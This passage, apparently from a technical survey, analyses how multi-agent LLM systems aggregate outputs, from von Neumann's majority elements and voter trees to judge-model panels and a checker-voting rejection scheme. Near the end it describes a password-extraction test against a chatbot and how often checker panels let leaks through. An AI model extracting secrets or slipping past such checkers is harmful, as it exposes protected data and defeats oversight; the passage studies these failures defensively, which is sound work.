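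The opposing argument is that no later step corrects the combiner's mistakes. Tunctürk and colleagues call the combination rule "a single point of failure". If the combiner drops a right answer, the agents that found it cannot restore it. Adding agents makes this weakness matter more. As coverage rises, the combiner has fewer chances to supply a right answer that every agent missed, and more questions on which it can only keep a right answer or lose it.

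Both arguments are correct, and their relative weight depends on how many questions the agents all miss. If that share settles at β as the pool grows, and r and g settle too, accuracy tends to

$$r(1-\beta)+g\beta.$$

If r = 95%, g = 20% and β = 5%, the limit is 91.3%, while a perfect selector would reach 95%. To beat that selector, the combiner would have to drop right answers on no more than about 1% of the questions where it has one. With β = 40% and g still at 20%, it could drop them on 13% and still beat the selector. Synthesis therefore helps most on tasks where the agents often all fail. Its accuracy can exceed the co-failure bound, but not the final-step bound.

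To separate the two positions, an experiment would store sets of agent outputs, sort them by how many are right, and give the same sets to a combiner, a vote and a good checker. The combiner's model would also solve each question alone with the same budget. If synthesis adds knowledge, the combiner should beat the model working alone on sets where every answer is wrong. If the combiner is mainly a point of failure, it should lose to the checker on sets that contain right answers, and keep losing as the sets grow. Farmanfarmaian tested the model alone but used only four candidates, while Lee and colleagues varied the number of runs but did not test the model alone. Repeating Farmanfarmaian's design with two to sixty-four candidates and a current frontier model would measure $r_N$ and $g_N$ directly.

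## Using several aggregators instead of one

Running three aggregators and taking the majority of their outputs can reduce errors, but the step that takes the majority can add errors of its own. Suppose that each aggregator is wrong 5% of the time, the three err independently, the question has two possible answers, and the agents always supply good inputs. At least two of the aggregators are then wrong 0.7% of the time, and this is the system's error rate if a few lines of code count the outputs. If a fourth aggregator of the same kind combines the outputs instead and flips 5% of the results, the error rate rises to 5.7%, which is worse than using one aggregator.

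The fourth aggregator is the new last step, so its error rate limits the system's accuracy. The 0.7% figure also depends on the three aggregators making different mistakes, which is doubtful when all three are copies of one language model.

### Majority elements that make mistakes

Von Neumann studied what happens when a designer keeps adding layers of this kind. He takes any network with a yes-or-no output, builds three copies of it, and feeds their outputs to a majority element. The element returns the majority of its three inputs, except that with probability ε it returns the opposite. Let η be the probability that one copy is wrong. If the copies fail independently, at least two are wrong with probability 3η²−2η³, and the error rate of the combined output is

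$$\eta^*=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2-2\eta^3).$$

For a single layer, this is the flipping aggregator with three calls. The designer can then treat the whole assembly as one copy, build it three times and add another majority element. Each round triples the number of agent calls. With ε = 0.05 and agents that are wrong 30% of the time, the error rate develops like this:

| Rounds | Agent calls | Error rate |
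|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30.0% |
| 1 | 3 | 24.4% |
| 2 | 9 | 18.5% |
| 3 | 27 | 13.1% |
| 4 | 81 | 9.2% |
| 5 | 243 | 7.2% |
| 6 | 729 | 6.3% |
| Limit | – | 5.9% |

The limit is an error rate that another round leaves unchanged, so it solves η* = η. One solution is η = ½, because a majority of coin tosses is still a coin toss. Dividing out that solution leaves the quadratic

$$(1-2\varepsilon)\eta^2-(1-2\varepsilon)\eta+\varepsilon=0,$$

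whose roots are 1−η₀ and

$$\eta_0=\frac12\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{1-6\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}}\right).$$

When ε is below 1/6, added layers move any starting error rate below one half to η₀ and any rate above one half to 1−η₀. If the agents usually get a question wrong, the added layers therefore make the wrong answer nearly certain. When ε is 1/6 or more, the solutions η₀ and 1−η₀ no longer exist, and every starting error rate moves toward one half. With ε = 0.2, for example, agents that are wrong 10% of the time produce an output that is wrong 22% of the time after one layer, 27% after two and 31% after three.

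For ε = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, the floor η₀ is 0.0103, 0.059 and 0.146. It is always above ε, and for small ε it is about ε+3ε², where the first term is the chance that the last element itself errs and the second is the chance that two of its three inputs are wrong. A single vote over many calls, with a 5% chance that the final result is flipped, does slightly better, since its error rate tends to 5% rather than 5.9%. But its aggregator must take all the calls as input at once, while each element in the layered system takes at most three.

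The floor η₀ is also the break-even point for using three copies. One round of triplication lowers the error rate if it starts between η₀ and one half, and raises it if it starts below η₀. With ε = 0.05, for example, one round turns a 1% error rate into 5%.

Von Neumann was mainly interested in long computations, where errors accumulate from step to step. Majority elements can perform such a computation as well as correct its errors, but those that perform it are more prone to error. Their three inputs may legitimately differ, so a single wrong input can be enough to make the output wrong, and the error rate may be as high as ε+3η. Von Neumann therefore alternated these elements with others that only restore agreement. This design keeps errors under control if ε is below 0.0073. At ε = 0.0041, the final error rate stays at or below 2% however long the computation is.

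The number of parts roughly triples with every step, so a computation of 160 steps would need about 2×10⁷⁶ times as many parts, which von Neumann put somewhat above the number of electrons in the universe. The figure of 0.0073 is specific to this design, and he noted that more triplication at each step would relax it. The threshold of 1/6 is firmer, because above it a three-input majority element cannot reduce errors even in the most favourable position.

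### Carrying the answer on a bundle of lines

Another construction removes the error floor inside the machine with fewer components. Von Neumann sent each message along a bundle of N lines instead of a single line. The bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its lines are on and "no" if at most 7% are, and anything in between counts as a malfunction.

Every operation now uses N elements, one for each line of the output bundle. A restoring stage then shuffles the lines and passes them in small groups through further elements, so that more of the lines agree. With faultless majority elements, a bundle with 21% of its lines wrong leaves the restoring stage with about 12% wrong, and another pass would reduce that to about 4%.

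Von Neumann did the full calculation for a different element, the Sheffer stroke, which is off only when both of its inputs are on. Its error rate ε has to be below 0.0107, or the risk of malfunction stays above some fixed level however large the bundle is. With ε = 0.005, a bundle of 1,000 lines malfunctions in about 3% of operations, one of 2,000 lines in about 0.3%, and one of 10,000 lines in a few operations out of ten billion. At 10,000 lines, the machine is far more reliable than any of its parts. The final-step bound allows this because each element at the end of the machine controls only one line, and no single line decides the answer.

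Von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need a bundle of 14,000 lines in place of each single line to run for eight hours between errors. He judged this impractical for the technology of his day, though perhaps not for nerve cells.

The shuffling matters as much as the size of the bundle. If lines that share a source go to the same element, they tend to be wrong together, and the element passes their error on. Von Neumann assumed that any sufficiently complicated rearrangement would prevent this. The problem is worse for agent systems, because shuffling can separate errors that affect only some lines but can't remove a misconception that a language model repeats on nearly all of them.

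Someone or something must also read the bundle to determine whether 93% of the lines are on. Von Neumann's calculation treats that reading as a definition, so it includes no error for this step. If the machine has to light a single lamp for "yes", the one element that drives the lamp is wrong with probability ε. Trusting a single line from the bundle has the same drawback.

Bundling still makes the system much more reliable, because it runs the risk of an unreliable last step only once. In a computation of 1,000 steps where any mistake is fatal, single elements with ε = 0.005 would finish without error 0.7% of the time. With large bundles and one such element at the end to read the result, the figure is about 99.5%.

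### Triplicated voters

Lyons and Vanderkulk apply a smaller version of the same idea to computers. They divide a computer into modules, build each module three times, and place a separate voter in front of each copy. A failed voter then spoils only the copy it feeds, and the voters in front of the next module can override that copy's output. The failures here are permanent component breakdowns, but the same arithmetic applies to wrong answers.

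Let $R_0$ be the probability that the whole computer would work without redundancy, and $R_v$ the probability that the voting circuitry in front of one copy works. If the modules are equally reliable, one copy and its voter both work with probability $x=R_vR_0^{1/m}$. At least two of the three copies must work, for every one of the m modules, so the reliability of the computer is

$$R=\bigl(3x^2-2x^3\bigr)^m=\bigl(3R_v^2R_0^{2/m}-2R_v^3R_0^{3/m}\bigr)^m.$$

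Their example is a computer that has to run for as long as its average time to failure, which gives $R_0$ = 0.368, with voters of reliability 0.999. The formula gives these results:

| Modules (m) | Reliability |
|---|---|
| No redundancy | 0.368 |
| 1 | 0.306 |
| 10 | 0.769 |
| 67 | 0.952 |
| 1,000 | 0.988 |
| 10,000 | 0.964 |
| 100,000 | 0.737 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.050 |

Triplicating the computer as a single unit makes it less reliable, because each copy fails more often than it works. Dividing it into modules helps at first, because two copies of the same small module seldom both fail. But each module adds three voters. Once the modules are very small, nearly all the failures come from voters, and dividing further only adds more voters. As m grows without limit, the reliability falls to zero.

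The best number of modules follows from an approximation. Write A for $-\ln R_0$ and v for $-\ln R_v$. When the parts are reliable, a copy and its voter fail with probability of about v+A/m, and two of the three fail with probability of about three times the square of that. Over all m modules this gives

$$\ln R\approx-3m\left(v+\frac{A}{m}\right)^2=-3\left(v\sqrt m+\frac{A}{\sqrt m}\right)^2.$$

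The two terms in the last bracket have a fixed product, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. That happens at

$$m_0=\frac{A}{v}=\frac{\ln R_0}{\ln R_v},$$

where the reliability is about $e^{-12\ln R_0\ln R_v}$. In the example, $m_0$ is 1,000 and the reliability is 0.988. At this point a module and its voter fail equally often.

The most reliable design, at $m_0$, is rarely worth the extra hardware. If failures are proportional to the amount of circuitry, the voters at $m_0$ take up as much hardware as all the modules, and the computer is six times its original size. With 67 modules, the reliability is still 0.95, and the computer is only 3.2 times its original size.

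Replicating the voters improves reliability here. With one voter for each module instead of three, the failure of any voter would stop the computer, and the best reliability would be about 0.90, reached with about fifty modules. Triplicating the voters raises the best reliability to 0.988, which cuts failures from about 10% to 1.2%. The example favours replication because the voters fail independently and at a rate of one in a thousand.

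However, the formula counts the computer as working when two of its three final outputs are right, and leaves out the step that reduces those three outputs to one. In an agent system with ten steps in a row, one aggregator per step that is right 95% of the time limits the system's accuracy to about 60%. Suppose instead that each step has three such aggregators, and that each passes its result to its own copy of the next agent. If they err independently, at least two are right 99.3% of the time at each step, and the ceiling over ten steps is 93%. Adding one more 95% aggregator to reduce the last three outputs to one lowers the ceiling to just over 88%.

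Lyons and Vanderkulk also examine a module whose output goes to many others, such as the generator of a computer's timing pulses. When a designer triplicates the generator, voters on its outputs can correct its failures but can also add their own. Their formulas show that the voters help, to a close approximation, only if each is more reliable than the generator it checks. In an agent system, a language model that reviews the output of a simple, dependable tool could easily be less reliable than the tool.

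### Trees of aggregators

A single language model can read only a limited number of outputs, so a large system may arrange its aggregators in a tree. Each aggregator reads b outputs and passes one result to the next layer. Liu and colleagues work out when accuracy rises or falls from layer to layer.

They measure accuracy by its *bias*, which is twice the accuracy minus one. The bias is 0 for a coin toss, 0.4 for an agent that is right 70% of the time, and 1 for an agent that is always right. Each message on its way up is misread as its opposite with probability ε, which multiplies its bias by 1−2ε. The aggregator then takes a faultless majority of the b messages it has read. If the messages are only slightly better than chance and err independently, the majority multiplies their bias by

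$$c_b=\frac{b}{2^{\,b-1}}\binom{b-1}{(b-1)/2}.$$

One layer therefore multiplies a weak signal by a gain of (1−2ε)c_b. If the gain is above 1, a weak signal grows with each layer until it levels off. If the gain is 1 or less, even a strong signal fades to a coin toss as layers are added. For three inputs, c₃ = 3/2, and the condition is

$$\tfrac32(1-2\varepsilon)>1,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad\varepsilon<\tfrac16.$$

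This is von Neumann's threshold again. Larger groups tolerate more noise, though with diminishing returns:

| Inputs per aggregator (b) | c_b | Largest tolerable ε |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.50 | 16.7% |
| 5 | 1.88 | 23.3% |
| 7 | 2.19 | 27.1% |
| 11 | 2.71 | 31.5% |

The level at which accuracy settles differs from von Neumann's, because the noise is in a different place. In his network the element can flip the result of the final vote. In the tree the noise affects the messages between layers, and nothing disturbs the result of the top vote. For three inputs, the bias settles at $\sqrt{(3\gamma-2)/\gamma^3}$, where γ = 1−2ε. The table compares the two limits:

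| ε | Error with a flip after the last vote | Error with a faultless last vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.03% | 0.03% |
| 0.05 | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| 0.10 | 14.6% | 5.8% |
| 0.15 | 31.1% | 23.0% |

If the tree's answer passes through one more noisy message, each figure in the last column becomes the one beside it. With ε = 0.05, four fifths of the remaining error in von Neumann's network therefore comes from that last step. The tree's error rate is below ε only because its model assumes no error at the top of the tree.

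Most of the benefit comes from the lower layers. With ε = 0.05 and agents that are right 70% of the time, six layers of three-way votes over 729 agents reach 98.3% accuracy. The limit is 99.0%, so further layers can add less than one percentage point.

Correlated inputs reduce the gain. Liu and colleagues assume that with probability ρ all the inputs to an aggregator are right or wrong together, in which case its vote cannot correct anything. The gain for weak signals becomes

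$$(1-2\varepsilon)\bigl[\rho+(1-\rho)\,c_b\bigr],$$

and with three inputs the tree needs

$$\varepsilon<\frac{1-\rho}{2(3-\rho)}.$$

Correlation between the inputs' errors could matter a lot. On MMLU-Pro, Chen measured error correlations of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between samples from one model. With ε = 0.05, a three-way tree settles at an error rate of 1.0% if its inputs are independent and 6.4% if their correlation is 0.42. At 0.80, the tolerable noise is only 4.5%, which is below ε, so the tree's error rate approaches 50%.

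These last figures are a rough guide at best, because the model applies the same correlation at every layer and treats joint failure of the inputs as an independent event at each aggregator. Real errors tend to depend on the question. On a question that most of the agents get wrong, successive layers would move towards the wrong answer, as von Neumann's recursion does when the starting error rate is above one half.

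The evidence for the threshold comes from simulations. Liu and colleagues simulated trees with five inputs per aggregator, messages misread 20% of the time, and agents that are right 52.5% of the time. They varied the correlation ρ from 0 to 0.8, and the results followed the formula closely, with growth turning into decay at about ρ = 0.24. This confirms the mathematics, since the simulation draws its errors from the same model as the formula. The work doesn't test whether aggregators built from language models behave this way, and it connects the theory to published experiments only in general terms.

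### Panels of judge models

The most common way to replicate an aggregator is to ask several judge models about each candidate answer and accept it if most of them do. Code counts the verdicts, so the count adds practically no error, and the remaining errors are mistakes that the judges share.

Iyengar assigns each candidate its own probability of being accepted by a single judge call. One wrong answer may fool a judge 5% of the time and another 75% of the time. As the number of calls grows, a majority vote accepts nearly every candidate whose acceptance probability is above one half and rejects nearly every candidate below it. Repeated judging, like repeated answering, therefore makes the panel more likely to return its usual verdict, whether that verdict is right or wrong.

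Let $\tau_k$ and $f_k$ be the shares of right and wrong candidates that a majority of k calls accepts. For a question on which a share p of candidates is right, the precision ceiling, which limits a system that picks among accepted answers, is

$$\frac{p\,\tau_k}{p\,\tau_k+(1-p)f_k}.$$

Going from one call to k lowers this ceiling exactly when

$$\frac{f_k}{f_1}>\frac{\tau_k}{\tau_1},$$

so that acceptances of wrong answers grow by a larger factor than acceptances of right ones.

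Iyengar gives an example in which 40% of candidates are right. Judges always accept the same 90% of right answers and never accept the rest, so extra calls don't change which right answers are accepted. Of the wrong answers, 60% are persuasive. A call accepts each persuasive wrong answer with probability 0.75 and each of the other wrong answers with probability 0.05. One call therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers, while a very large panel accepts 60% of them, so the ceiling drops from 56% to 50%.

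The ceiling can rise even when a panel accepts more wrong answers, if it also accepts more right ones. Suppose the wrong answers are the same as before, but a call accepts each right answer with probability 0.6. A very large panel then accepts all the right answers, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

To test this on real verdicts, Iyengar used answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, each of which eight judge models had already accepted or rejected. A "call" meant drawing one of the eight stored verdicts at random. More calls therefore bring the result closer to the majority view of the same eight judges, and do not add new ones. These are the results of moving from one call to nine:

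| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | 0.507 to 0.534 | Multiplied by 0.75 |
| Acceptance of right answers | 0.931 to 0.955 | Multiplied by 1.07 |
| Questions on which the ceiling moved | Fell on 61% | Rose on 86% |
| Average ceiling | About 0.72 for both | 0.569 to 0.638 |
| Change in success rate | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2, +3.3 and +4.8 points |

The three gains on GPQA are for 4, 16 and 64 candidates per question. On MATH-500, nine times as many judge calls brought no useful gain at any number of candidates, probably because the judges accepted the same wrong answers. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

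On GPQA, a forecast from the judges' average acceptance rates predicted a gain of 10.0 points at 64 candidates, about twice the true gain. The judges were better at telling right answers from wrong ones on some questions than on others, which the averages don't show. A forecast that kept each question's candidates and verdicts together predicted a gain of 4.6 points.

An example shows why replication removes only part of an aggregator's error. Suppose a judge gives a wrong verdict 10% of the time overall. On 8% of questions it is wrong on 70% of its calls, and on the rest it is wrong on about 5%. Taking the majority of three calls lowers the error rate to 6.9%, because the occasional mistakes on ordinary questions mostly cancel. With nine calls the rate is 7.2%, and with very many it is 8%, because the majority is then wrong on all the difficult questions. If the judge instead had a 10% error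 rate on every question, nine calls would lower the rate to 0.1%.

### Checking an answer and generating another

Watts and Sokol reach a far more optimistic result in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, a 2026 workshop paper. In their method, a model generates an output and n checkers vote on it. If at least k approve, the system returns the output. Otherwise, it generates a new one and repeats the vote. They prove that, with suitable choices of n and k, the failure rate falls exponentially as the average cost rises.

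The proof relies on choosing the threshold well. Suppose the generator produces a right output and a wrong one equally often, and that each checker approves the right one with probability 0.9 and the wrong one with probability 0.7. A simple majority is useless in a large panel, because both outputs nearly always pass. A threshold of 80% lies between the two approval rates, and separates them better as the panel grows:

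| Checkers | Approvals needed | Right output passes | Wrong output passes | Share of returned outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 93.0% | 38.3% | 29% |
| 50 | 40 | 99.1% | 7.9% | 7.4% |
| 100 | 80 | 99.9% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

By the law of large numbers, the share of approvals for each output settles near that output's approval rate as n grows. The chance that the wrong output reaches 80% approval shrinks exponentially with n, while the resources needed grow roughly in proportion to n.

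This requires two kinds of independence. First, the checks of a given output have to be separate random draws. If every checker reads the same misleading search result, they can all approve a wrong output, and adding checkers does not reduce that risk. Second, each new output has to be generated independently of the rejected ones.

The proof also assumes that the output with the highest approval rate is safe. Checkers may all tend to approve some wrong outputs, as long as they approve some right output even more often. If a wrong output has the highest approval rate, a stricter threshold makes the system more likely to return it. In the example, swapping the two approval rates would make 98.4% of returned outputs wrong with 100 checkers.

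Watts and Sokol tested the method on two prompts. In the first, a user insists on a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, and GPT-4o-mini ended with an incorrect answer in 62 of 100 trials. With six checkers, 15.6% of 1,000 approved answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked answer. In the second, a customer tries to extract a password from a chatbot running on GPT-3.5. About 15% of the generated responses leaked the password, compared with 3.2% of the approved ones. The paper gives the threshold as four approvals out of six, but its predicted failure rates match a threshold of three.

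In the password test, the checkers let through 32 of 168 leaks, or 19%. In earlier trials, a single checker had approved about 18% of leaks. If every leak had that approval rate, and three approvals were enough, only 8% would have passed. Some leaks are evidently much harder to spot than others, so a calculation based on the average approval rate underestimates how many the panel lets through.

Watts and Sokol also estimate that the method could reach one failure in a trillion at 109 times the cost of an unchecked output on the mathematics problem, and at 160 times on the password task. These estimates are extrapolated from 100 and 50 sampled outputs, respectively, and assume that checkers approve no rare wrong output as readily as the best right one. If the generator produced such a wrong output once in 10,000 attempts on the mathematics problem, the failure rate would stay above roughly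 one in 10,000, and a sample of 100 would miss the output 99% of the time. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee the assumption when the number of possible outputs is vast, and they recommend testing each application before relying on it.

Their theorem is compatible with Iyengar's results, which concern a simple majority. A stricter rule, such as seven approvals out of eight, might have done better on MATH-500. The improvement would depend on how many questions have a right answer that the judges are more likely to approve than any wrong one. Six or more judges approved a third of the wrong answers, which suggests that some questions have no such right answer. Even if the error rate fell exponentially on each of the other questions, these would keep the error rate for the whole benchmark from reaching zero.

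### Where the chain of aggregators ends

Every arrangement in this section still has a last step, but in a different place. Three aggregators need a combiner, a bundle needs a reader, a tree has a top node, and a panel of judges needs someone to count its votes. If another layer is added to correct the combiner, that layer becomes the last step.

The chain of aggregators can end at a step with negligible error, such as a program that counts votes. This only works if the program can compare the outputs, which it can't do with three reports that language models have written in their own words.

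Instead of merging three reports, a designer can often have a panel vote yes or no on whether to accept a single report. Code can count the votes exactly, so aggregation no longer limits accuracy. The panel's shared mistakes still limit it, and the system can no longer combine the best parts of several reports.

The chain can also end with the user. A system can show all three reports, or one report along with the panel's vote split, and let the user decide. This preserves information that a forced choice would discard. But if the user picks a wrong report in 5% of the cases where a right one was on the screen, then ε is 5%, and adding a fourth report will not lower it.
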